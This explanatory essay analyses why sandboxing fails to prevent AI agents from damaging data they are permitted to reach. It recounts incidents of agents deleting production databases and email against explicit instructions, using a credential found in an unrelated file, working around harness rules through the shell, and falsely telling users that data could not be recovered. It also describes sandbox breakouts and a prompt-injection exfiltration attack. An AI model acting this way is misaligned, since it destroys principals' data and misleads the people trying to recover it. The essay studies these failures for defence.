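# Why containment does not stop damage an AI system is authorized to do

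## Containment, permission and intent

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, rather than only answering in text as a chatbot does. It runs commands on a computer, edits files, queries databases or sends mail, often in a long series of steps that nobody reviews one by one. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Because an agent's mistakes have real effects, developers use containment, which is a set of technical limits on what an AI system can reach. A common form is the sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and network connections.

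Containment limits what an AI system can reach, in order to prevent breakout, in which the system gets past those limits. But an agent can also do damage with access it already has. A coding agent that is allowed to write to a database can also delete the data in it, and agents have done this without breaking through any of their limits. How agents work, and the different things people mean when they call an action "authorized", help explain why containment does little to prevent such damage.

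### How an agent acts

The model at the centre of an agent produces only text. A separate program, the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for a specific action, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the main product is often the files the agent wrote or edited along the way rather than the final answer.

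The meaning of "harness" varies slightly. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, uses the word for all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects, and calls the world in which the task takes place the "environment". *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses "harness" more narrowly for the instructions and guardrails around the model. Under both definitions, the harness applies permission rules to a tool call and can run the call, refuse it, or stop and ask the user.

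Many tool calls go to other computers and require a credential, such as a password, key or access token, that a server accepts as proof of who is calling. The server checks the credential but not the reason for the request. Lim and Neo (2026) built a test scenario around this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. The user asks a coding agent to upload some code, the server rejects the agent's own credential, and a valid credential belonging to a named colleague is in a nearby file. If the agent uses that credential, the upload goes through under the colleague's name, and the server treats it like any other login.

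### What a sandbox restricts

By default, a program runs with the rights of the person who started it. If a user can delete a thesis, so can any program the user launches. An operating-system sandbox takes away some of these inherited rights. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes one such mechanism in the Linux kernel, which is meant to restrict "ambient rights", such as general access to files or the network, for a chosen set of processes.

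Agent products use mechanisms of this kind, with similar defaults. Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent. According to its *Sandboxing* documentation, the agent's commands can read most of the file system but write only inside the open project and a temporary folder, and they cannot use the network until the user approves it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives similar defaults for Codex. Both products also keep the `.git` folder read-only, because the version-control program Git stores the project's history there. The limits also apply to any program that a command starts. Anthropic uses a heavier form of containment for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system. The agent can see only the folders that the user has chosen to share, and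 the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

An agent in a well-configured sandbox cannot delete unrelated personal files. One gap in this protection is that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex. Bolin notes that other tools, including those that connect through the Model Context Protocol (a standard for linking models to outside services), have to enforce their own limits. An agent that reaches a company database through such a tool may therefore be limited only by what the credential allows.

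OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical boundary, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. By design, actions that the sandbox already allows run without extra review. That is much of the appeal, since the user no longer has to confirm every trivial step, but it also means that harmful actions can run if they fall within the boundary. If a user grants an agent write access to the whole home directory, the sandbox enforces only that restriction, and according to Zed it "will not (and should not!)" stop the agent from planting a malicious login key there.

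### Three senses of "authorized"

Suppose a researcher tells a coding agent, "Clean up this project folder. Delete the old files and the Git branches we no longer need." The sandbox lets the agent write only inside the folder, excluding `.git`. Agents also have standing instructions, kept in a file, to leave the subfolder `raw/` alone. Another subfolder, `old_results/`, holds the only copy of the measurements behind a paper now under review, although its name makes it sound like leftovers.

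| Possible action | Does the system accept it? | Do the instructions allow it? | Would the researcher want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary build files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete `raw/` | Yes | No | No |
| Delete `old_results/` | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Delete an abandoned Git branch | No | Yes | Yes |

Each column gives one sense in which people call an action authorized. Whether the system accepts an action depends on file modes, sandbox rules and credentials. Whether the instructions cover it depends on what the principal said, plus some interpretation. The last column is what the principal would say if shown the action and its consequences in advance. The system accepts the deletion of `raw/`, but the instructions don't cover it and the principal would not approve it. Deleting `old_results/` is harder to judge, because the researcher did say "old files" but also said "we no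 longer need", and an agent could find out whether the files are still needed only by looking inside or asking. The system can also block an authorized action, as with the Git branch, where the sandbox stops a step that the researcher wanted and asked for.

The example is invented, but Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar case in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They gave four agent products a casual request to tidy a folder of five files: two project files, two that were obviously rubbish, and a backup that held the only copy of some production credentials (passwords and keys for a live system). A cautious agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest, but three of the four deleted the backup.

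The literature uses "authorized" in different senses. Qu and colleagues call this behaviour an authorization problem. They formally define an action as overeager if the prompt does not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place on a list of sensitive places. "Explicitly or implicitly" combines the second and third columns of the table. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, discusses the same experiments and calls the extra actions "individually authorized", because each was within the agent's granted capability. Qu and colleagues therefore call the deletion unauthorized while Rashidi calls it authorized, and both are right because their senses of the word correspond to different columns.

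The word "permission" is best reserved for what the computer system will let the agent do, whatever anyone intended or instructed. An authorized-but-harmful action is then one that the agent's permissions allow and that causes damage its principal did not want. An overeager action goes beyond what a harmless request asked for or implied. Actions are often both, but not always. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake nobody mentioned is overeager but does no harm. If a principal confuses two tables and names the wrong one for deletion, an agent that deletes only that table destroys data the principal wanted to keep, without being overeager.

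Overeagerness also differs from malice. Lim and Neo distinguish it from scheming and sabotage, in which a model works towards goals that diverge from the user's. An overeager model tries to do what the user asked but goes too far. In one of their examples, taken from OpenAI's account of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, a user wanted a job kept alive. When the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it.

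Some apparent limits are really instructions. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, an agent needs to edit a read-only file and could make it writable with a single command. If the system lets the agent remove the protection, then editing the file is within the agent's permissions, and the read-only mark works like a "keep out" sign on an unlocked door. The mark may well deter a considerate agent, but it should not count as containment.

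### Permitted and harmful actions as sets

Set notation makes the central distinction exact. An action here is a particular step at a particular moment, such as deleting this folder now, with its present contents, rather than the delete command in general. Let *P* be the set of actions that the computer system's rules allow the agent, *H* the set of actions that would cause damage the principal does not want, and *E* the set of actions that the agent actually carries out.

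Containment, when it works, guarantees that every action is a permitted one:

*E* ⊆ *P*

Safety requires that no action is a harmful one:

*E* ∩ *H* = ∅

The first condition guarantees the second, whatever the agent does, only if *P* and *H* share no actions. If some action is in both sets, an agent that takes only that action satisfies the first condition and violates the second. Deleting `old_results/` in the clean-up example is such an action.

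In a breakout, the first condition fails because a flaw lets the agent do something the rules forbid. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task. Better sandboxes are the right response, but even a perfect one would guarantee only that the agent's actions are permitted (*E* ⊆ *P*).

For some agents, the permitted actions (*P*) and the harmful ones (*H*) hardly overlap. When Claude runs code inside Anthropic's chat product, it works in a container on Anthropic's servers, where files disappear at the end of the session and it has no access to the user's own files. It can damage very little there, though Anthropic concedes that the container also limits what Claude can accomplish. The overlap is usually larger for an agent that may change anything valuable, because an agent allowed to edit a file to improve it can also ruin it. Narrower permissions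 reduce the overlap but rarely remove it without also making the agent useless.

The overlap includes data theft as well as deletions. An outside researcher showed Anthropic an attack on Claude Cowork, whose network rules allow traffic only to a short list of addresses. One of them was Anthropic's own server, which the product needs to run. A file in the user's folder carried hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account on the approved server. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. The rule had put into *P* every operation that the approved destinations offer, including uploads to a stranger's account, although Anthropic's engineers had thought of it as a list of safe destinations. Anthropic has since blocked this particular attack with a proxy that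 rejects every key except the one issued to the session.

An agent with an overlap may work for years without touching *H*. In that case, the model's behaviour, luck or someone watching prevented the harm, rather than containment. Anthropic makes the same distinction when it says that training and instructions shape what an agent tends to do, while the environment determines what it is able to do.

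### Confinement and side effects

Two older lines of research lie behind this distinction, one concerned with walls and the other with what happens inside them.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), an operating systems paper, considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. Even if the customer grants access only to the items the service needs, the service may not perform as advertised, or it may leak the data to its owner. Lampson called preventing leaks the confinement problem and devoted the rest of the note to it, listing channels as subtle as the amount on the bill or the load on the machine. He gave bad performance two sentences, writing that it seemed to have no general technical solution "short of program certification" and that the customer would at least have the incorrect output as evidence in a claim for restitution. That remedy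 is reasonable when a service returns a result the customer can inspect and discard, but inadequate when an agent writes directly into its principal's only copy of the data.

Researchers on advanced AI studied the same theme as "boxing". In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", a system that affects the world only by answering questions, and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. A sufficiently capable oracle might, for instance, persuade or bribe its keepers to release it. In the notation above, even when *P* contains only answers, some of them are also in *H*. Much of the worry was about release, which is hardly an issue with today's agents because the operator gives them shell access and the database password at the start.

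The second line of research starts from the objective. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) used the example of an office-cleaning robot to describe the problem of negative side effects, which is how to keep a system from harming its surroundings while it pursues its goal. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a follow-up that turned several such problems into small test environments, explains the mechanism with a robot that has to carry a box across a room. People who give that order also want the vase in the way to survive, but they don't say so, and an objective that mentions only the box gives the robot no reason to avoid the vase. The corresponding test is based on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Most remedies proposed at the time penalised an agent for its impact on the world,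 measured against what would have happened if it had done nothing. Containment would not protect the vase, because the robot breaks it while doing its assigned job in the room where it is supposed to be.

The two lines of research remain mostly separate, even though agents now work on real machines inside sandboxes. Rashidi sorted 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the security of agent execution and found only one that measured unrequested actions on harmless tasks. None of the papers on access control dealt with such actions. The mechanisms in those papers determine whether a type of action is permitted, which Rashidi points out is a different question from whether a particular action should happen now.

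## What happened when agents deleted databases, files and repositories

Most of what outsiders know about these deletions comes from the people who lost the data, who often posted about it within days, while still angry. Their accounts tend to be precise about the commands but less reliable about who was to blame. In two of the best-documented cases, the company that ran the platform also responded, and the two sides agree on the basic facts.

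The agents that deleted databases and mail did not need to hack anything, because the servers accepted their commands as valid requests. By contrast, OpenAI disclosed a breakout in July 2026, saying that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during an evaluation. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the breakout "a significant security incident".

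### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry, was building an app for that community on Replit. Replit's users describe what they want in ordinary language, and an agent writes and runs the code. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the app's database, and Replit apps at the time used one database for both development and live data. SaaStr had assumed there were two. The agent therefore had access to live data by default, without anyone having decided to trust it with that data.

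Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. A company with its own engineers can make its systems reject changes during a freeze. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a chat, with eleven warnings in capital letters, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce it. After queries to the database came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

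The deletion was authorized only in the sense that the database accepted the commands. Lemkin's instructions forbade them, and he did not want the result.

When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent replied that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. This was false, and Lemkin got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

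Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes including separate development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risk to their code. Replit now gives each published app its own production database. This separation is probably the most important change, because an agent confined to the development database cannot delete customer records even if it ignores every instruction. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

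Accounts differ on when the deletion happened and what was lost. Gizmodo places it on the eighth day of Lemkin's experiment, while SaaStr puts it after nine days. NDTV reported that the agent had deleted an entire code base, but Lemkin and Masad both describe the loss of data from a database.

### OpenClaw and the missing instruction

In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who was trying it out as a mail assistant. Yue had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox before she connected it to her main one, which was much larger.

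A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a long job outgrows that limit, the harness may replace the older parts with a summary, a step known as compaction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's account that compaction dropped the instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting. She repeatedly told it to stop but could not stop it from her phone, and had to run to the computer it was working on.

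TechBriefly reports the loss of more than 200 emails. The headline of LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* says the agent deleted the "entire inbox", but the article mentions hundreds of emails, some deleted and some archived. The AI Incident Database reports only that the agent "tried" to delete emails. It is unclear whether Yue recovered any deleted emails.

The mail account accepted the deletions even though Yue had forbidden them. If her explanation is right, the model's instruction was lost in a summary before it acted. The deletions still count as forbidden, since it would be odd if a summary could give an agent authority to empty its principal's inbox. But the agent did not disobey as a person who remembered the order would have. The Replit agent may also have lost Lemkin's freeze instruction after more than 100 hours of work with him, though nobody has shown that it did.

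The weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox were weaker evidence than they looked, because the inbox was small and probably never filled the model's context. If so, the trial never tested the step that failed.

### DataTalks.Club and `terraform destroy`

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another of his websites to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He recounts the night almost hour by hour in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the fullest post-mortem of any of these incidents.

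The job used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources such as servers, networks and databases to match a written description. Terraform records the real resources it manages in a state file. If the file is missing, Terraform treats everything in the description as not yet built. The command `terraform destroy` removes the resources listed in the state file.

Grigorev already used Terraform for the course platform, and he added the new website to the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude recommended keeping the two separate, but he overruled it. He had also recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. The evening then went as follows:

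1. At about 10 p.m. Claude ran Terraform without the state file, and Terraform began to build a second copy of infrastructure that already existed. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
2. He told Claude to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool, so that only those would go. Claude reported that it had identified them and was deleting them.
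3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison.
4. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. Claude wrote that it could not finish the clean-up this way and that `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this logical and let it go ahead.

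By about 11 p.m. the platform's database, network, servers and load balancers were gone. The database had held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS had taken nightly snapshots of it, and those were gone too.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That accounts for the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` would have been fairly safe while the original state file was missing, because the new file Terraform had just written listed only the duplicates. The command became dangerous when Grigorev fetched the correct state file. An hour earlier, it would have removed only the duplicates.

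Grigorev had asked only for the duplicates to be removed, but he saw the agent announce `terraform destroy` and let it proceed without knowing what the command would now delete. It is therefore harder to say than in Lemkin's case whether Grigorev's instructions allowed the deletion. He blames himself for delegating commands he should have reviewed and for relying on backups he had never fully tested.

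Several safeguards could have stopped the deletion. Terraform can show planned changes before making them, but Grigorev had let the agent handle both the plans and the commands, and the destructive command ran with automatic approval. Deletion protection for the database was off in both Terraform and AWS. Afterward, he paid for a higher tier of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and the support staff found a snapshot that was not visible in his account. AWS restored the snapshot, which included a table of 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

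OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), a machine-written summary, states that Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data". Readers who know the case only from incident databases may not realize that he got the data back after a day. He no longer lets agents run Terraform, and now reviews each plan and types the commands himself.

### PocketOS and the token in another file

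PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

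The agent needed an access token for that and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's server also accepted it for other operations, including deleting volumes. The agent sent a single call, and within nine seconds the production database was gone, along with every recent backup that Crane could see.

There were supposed to be barriers here too. The agent's standing rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop such commands. Railway also held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but only if the user deleted them through its website. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately,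 with no option to undo it. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window did not cover deletions made through the API.

Railway's server accepted the request as valid, so the agent was authorized to use the token in the sense that the system allowed it, but neither Crane's instructions nor his wishes covered the deletion. Replit's platform had given its agent the connection to Lemkin's database, whereas nobody at PocketOS had given this agent the domain token, which was merely within its reach. Many security engineers would call the use of a found credential unauthorized access, as they would if an employee borrowed a key from a colleague's drawer. The same objection applies to Lim and Neo's test, in which a colleague's credential was in a nearby file.

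The incident does not seem to have been a breakout, even though the agent's task was in the test environment and the damage was in production. The agent was assigned to work in the test environment but was not confined to it. Crane describes no technical limit that kept it from reading the file or contacting Railway.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers and that users had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. He concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest path produced too broad a token. Both are partly right. The limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, but Crane was also complaining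 about what it can do there. By Railway's own description, only its separate login scheme for third-party apps offers permissions that limit what a token can do. A token limited to the test environment would have saved the database, but one limited to PocketOS's production project might not have.

Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup, and he spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Railway says the data survived the loss of Crane's backups because it also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whatever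 the customer has configured. As with Grigorev's snapshot, the data was recovered from a copy that neither the agent nor the customer could reach. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

Reports give different dates for the deletion. Crane says a Railway post of 23 April appeared the day before it, which puts the deletion on Friday 24 April. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

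### A production database mistaken for a test one, and lost files

Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane eventually got their data back, but a developer whose case came to light in July 2026 could restore only part of the lost data from backups. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 confused the production environment with the test environment and destroyed the production database. Antipov presents the case as a lesson in the dangers of unrestricted rights. The word "confused" suggests that the developer wanted the operation run in the test environment. If so, the instruction covered the command but not its use on the production database. The server could not detect the mistake because the agent's credentials worked on both databases.

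On the same day, Will Madden, writing for the database tool maker Prisma, argued in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that these disasters are failures of tools more than of agents. He mentions posts about an agent that responded to a warning about a database's structure by deleting 87 tables. Madden has a product to promote, as the post belongs to a series about a new version of Prisma. Still, his argument fits the PocketOS case fairly well, because one company provided an undo button for the deletion on its website but not in its API. It fits the OpenClaw case less well, because the mail account worked normally and the agent mishandled its instructions.

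Losses of source code are less well documented than losses of databases, perhaps partly because Git makes many of them easy to repair. Git can restore the committed version of a deleted file, but not edits made since the last commit. The sandboxes that keep the `.git` folder read-only therefore protect the stored history, but the agent can still delete an afternoon's uncommitted work.

Crane's post also collects earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from December 2025. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands, deleting files that Git was tracking and terminating running processes. Crane tells the story second-hand and does not say how much uncommitted work the user lost. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user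 approves a plan. If that bug let the commands through, the case differs from Lemkin's, because software was supposed to enforce the restriction and failed. Fixing the bug would prevent a repeat, but no software enforced Lemkin's freeze, so there was no similar bug to fix.

According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code "allegedly" deleted that many of a developer's files in under two minutes. The figure should carry little weight until someone publishes a log. If it is right, Claude Code deleted more than 460 files a second, which would have left the developer little chance to step in.

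### Why an agent's confession explains little

After an agent deletes data, the owner often asks it why, and the answer attracts publicity. Crane published his agent's answer as a written confession, and Antipov's headline quotes another answer. Much of the press coverage of the Replit case repeated the agent's own explanation that it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results.

These replies are weak evidence of why the agents acted as they did. When a user asks for an explanation, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, including the commands and their output, and the model writes an answer that fits. The model can read what it did in the transcript, but its explanation may not match whatever led it to produce the command. The tone of the question also matters, since an angry message about a destroyed database is likely to produce an apology.

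The agent's confession in Crane's case shows some of the problems. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Railway's account independently confirms the token and the call, but nothing outside the agent's reply supports its claim about the guess. The agent also quoted a rule against itself, but that rule prohibits destructive Git commands, and deleting a Railway volume is not a Git command. The spirit of the rule may well cover the deletion, but a careful investigator would have noticed the mismatch, and the agent confessed without mentioning it.

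False statements about the damage can be worse than false statements about motives. SaaStr says the Replit agent's claim about rollback nearly prevented the recovery of the data. SaaStr calls this lying, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which would be enough to explain a wrong answer without any intent to deceive. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statements about the deletion instead of relying on them.

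Errors of this kind can also come before the damage. Claude told Grigorev that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them, which reassured him. His post-mortem is more useful than Crane's confession mainly because he also checked which state file Terraform had used, what the AWS event log recorded, and what the support staff found on their side.

### The Swedish series that no agent deleted

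Some reported deletions by AI agents involved no agent at all. In October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of the second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, weeks before its premiere. The story spread quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* attributed the deletion to the agent in its headline, qualified by "reportedly". Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality show?* (2026) was more careful and treated the agent's role as disputed.

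Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster TV4 investigated and found that a person had deleted the show by mistake, with no AI involved. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that a backup had also failed. TV4 is an interested party and has not published a technical report like Grigorev's. But its finding is the only one based on an investigation, and it reflects poorly on the people responsible for the server. The raw footage survived, but the series has to be edited again, and its premiere has moved to 2027.

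## How often agents cause such damage, and why

The Swedish series shows how an incident that never happened can end up in a count of agent failures. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports of agent incidents and compared each with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's post-mortem or the victim's own account. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected details in another 76, usually a number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two, including the Swedish series, conflicted with their sources.

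Most reports of such damage are roughly right about what happened, but it is much harder to learn from them how often it happens. To measure that, researchers have to run agents many times and count how often they cause damage, which they can do only in situations they have set up themselves.

### Damage to files on users' own computers

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without asking for approval.) The study excludes cases where the user explicitly requested the destructive action. Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw that had not yet caused harm. The damage figures come from the 207 reports in the first two groups, excluding any that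 lack the relevant information.

Agents overwrote or otherwise changed files in 44% of these reports, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Overwriting a file can be as bad as deleting it. Agents replaced working source code with placeholders, cut files to zero bytes, and replaced real data with generated data.

In 42% of the reports, the harm reached outside the project folder, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). The default sandboxes in Zed and Codex would probably have protected the system files and the user's other files, since they block writing outside the project. They would not have kept an agent from reading most secrets, although their network limits might have kept it from sending them anywhere. Stricter sandboxes can block legitimate work, because agents often have good reasons to leave the project folder. For example, programs read their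 settings from the home folder, and package managers install software in shared folders. Even a sandbox that perfectly confined the agent to the project folder would not have prevented the damage in the other 58% of reports, because it happened inside that folder.

The losses were often permanent. Where the outcome is known, 23% of cases ended in total loss of the data and 17% in partial loss, typically of work not yet committed to Git. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and only 31% were easy to repair. These outcomes are worse than the famous database deletions suggest. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all got their data back, but hosting companies rarely hold hidden copies of the files on people's laptops.

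In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. It apologized in 21%, and in 11% it made false statements about what had happened. Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, but some found out later, and some victims of leaked credentials never did.

Zhong and colleagues also classified the causes of all 290 reports, many of which had more than one. The model contributed to 168. Most often it did something other than what the user meant, such as deleting files it was supposed to archive, or it took the right task too far. Sometimes it just wrote a command incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because a shell reads an unquoted "~" as that directory. In 56 reports the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of these, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context,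 which is also how Yue explained the loss of her email. A better model alone would not fix this, because it could not follow an instruction missing from its context.

The harness contributed to 218 reports, more than the model did. In 77 of them, the agent got around a rule by using the shell. For example, if the harness refused to open a file through its file-reading tool, the agent might print it with a shell command that the rule did not cover. Users contributed to 105 reports, 80 of them because they had turned on automatic approval. These findings led Zhong and colleagues to build YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

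The high figure for harnesses may partly reflect where the reports came from. Of the 290 reports, 205 are GitHub issues, which are public threads where people report software faults. People who write there are likely to have a complaint about the product, and those who blamed themselves may not have written at all.

### Why a collection of incidents gives no failure rate

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection of incidents built specifically for agents. The collection holds 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, and 92 of them are failures without an attacker. Of those 92, 44 involve physical machines that act autonomously without a generative model, and in a few others the AI system did not itself act. In the remaining 38, a generative AI system took the action, and 34 of those caused real harm.

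The registry can't show what fraction of agent runs cause harm, because it includes only an unknown share of the harmful runs and doesn't record the total number of runs. Thirty-four harmful failures would be a lot among ten thousand agent sessions but very few among ten billion.

The share of the registry's records that involve real harm depends heavily on who publishes them. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involve real harm. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of these records, nearly all presumably demonstrations, and excluding them raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Reports also seldom mention safeguards that worked.

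Comparisons within the registry have the same problem. Real harm appears in 8% of the records on agents that need approval for consequential steps and in 54% of those on fully autonomous agents, but this is weak evidence that approval prevents harm. Only 25 records concern agents that need approval, and in 23 of them researchers had reported a vulnerability or demonstrated an attack. Such records almost never involve real harm, whatever the agent's design. Kumar and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about autonomy.

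The rise in reported incidents is also a poor guide to how often agents cause damage. Wang and colleagues counted 63 incidents in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026, after excluding events that did not depend on an agent's own decision. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Agents may have become more reckless, but it is at least as likely that more people were using them and that more people knew such stories were worth posting. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases without an attacker, but a larger count would not show which explanation is right either.

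Collections of incidents are more useful for showing what kinds of harm reach the public. Wang and colleagues found 72 incidents that had caused harm in actual use. Of these, 62 involved no attacker, and only two involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. By contrast, 88 of 89 demonstrations by researchers involved an attacker. Some of this gap may come from attacks going unnoticed, since a stolen password is easier to overlook than a missing database, but it would take a great many unnoticed attacks to account for all of it.

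Data loss was the most common harm in actual use, accounting for 32 of the 72 incidents. Only 10 were breaches of containment. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as the production database instead of the test one (23 incidents), and what Wang and colleagues call unchecked authority (21). In cases of unchecked authority, the agent did roughly what its principal asked but took a drastic step for which a human organization would have required confirmation or set a limit.

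### Tests with harmless requests

In experiments, researchers know how many times they ran the agent, so they can calculate a rate. OverEager-Bench, the source of the folder-tidying example in the first section, consists of 500 harmless requests. Qu and colleagues ran them about 7,500 times in all, on four agent products with various models. Each scenario contains traps, which are actions that the request does not cover, such as deleting the only copy of some credentials. A program checks the commands, the agent's file operations and the state of the files before and after each run. A scenario qualified for the benchmark only if a cautious script could finish the task while setting off fewer traps than a reckless one. On average, agents set off at least one trap in 10.8% of runs.

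Qu and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the agent the limits of its task. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in a passage stating what the user did and did not consent to. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the passage and 17.1% without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% with the passage and 15.8% without it. Tests whose prompts list the limits therefore make agents look safer than they would be with ordinary users, who rarely write such lists.

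A clear statement of scope probably helps, but nobody has established how much, and the evidence doesn't show that it nearly eliminates the problem. In the main set of 500 scenarios, where the wording, the files and the traps varied too, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A repeat of the small experiment with a third model, again without the passage, gave a rate of 6.6%, while the first had given 21.1%.

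*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, tested four agent products with five models each, running each combination 500 times. In 19.51% of these 10,000 runs, the agent did more than a harmless request called for. In one typical case, the user asked for help moving a database to a new layout, and all four products copied live production credentials into a file.

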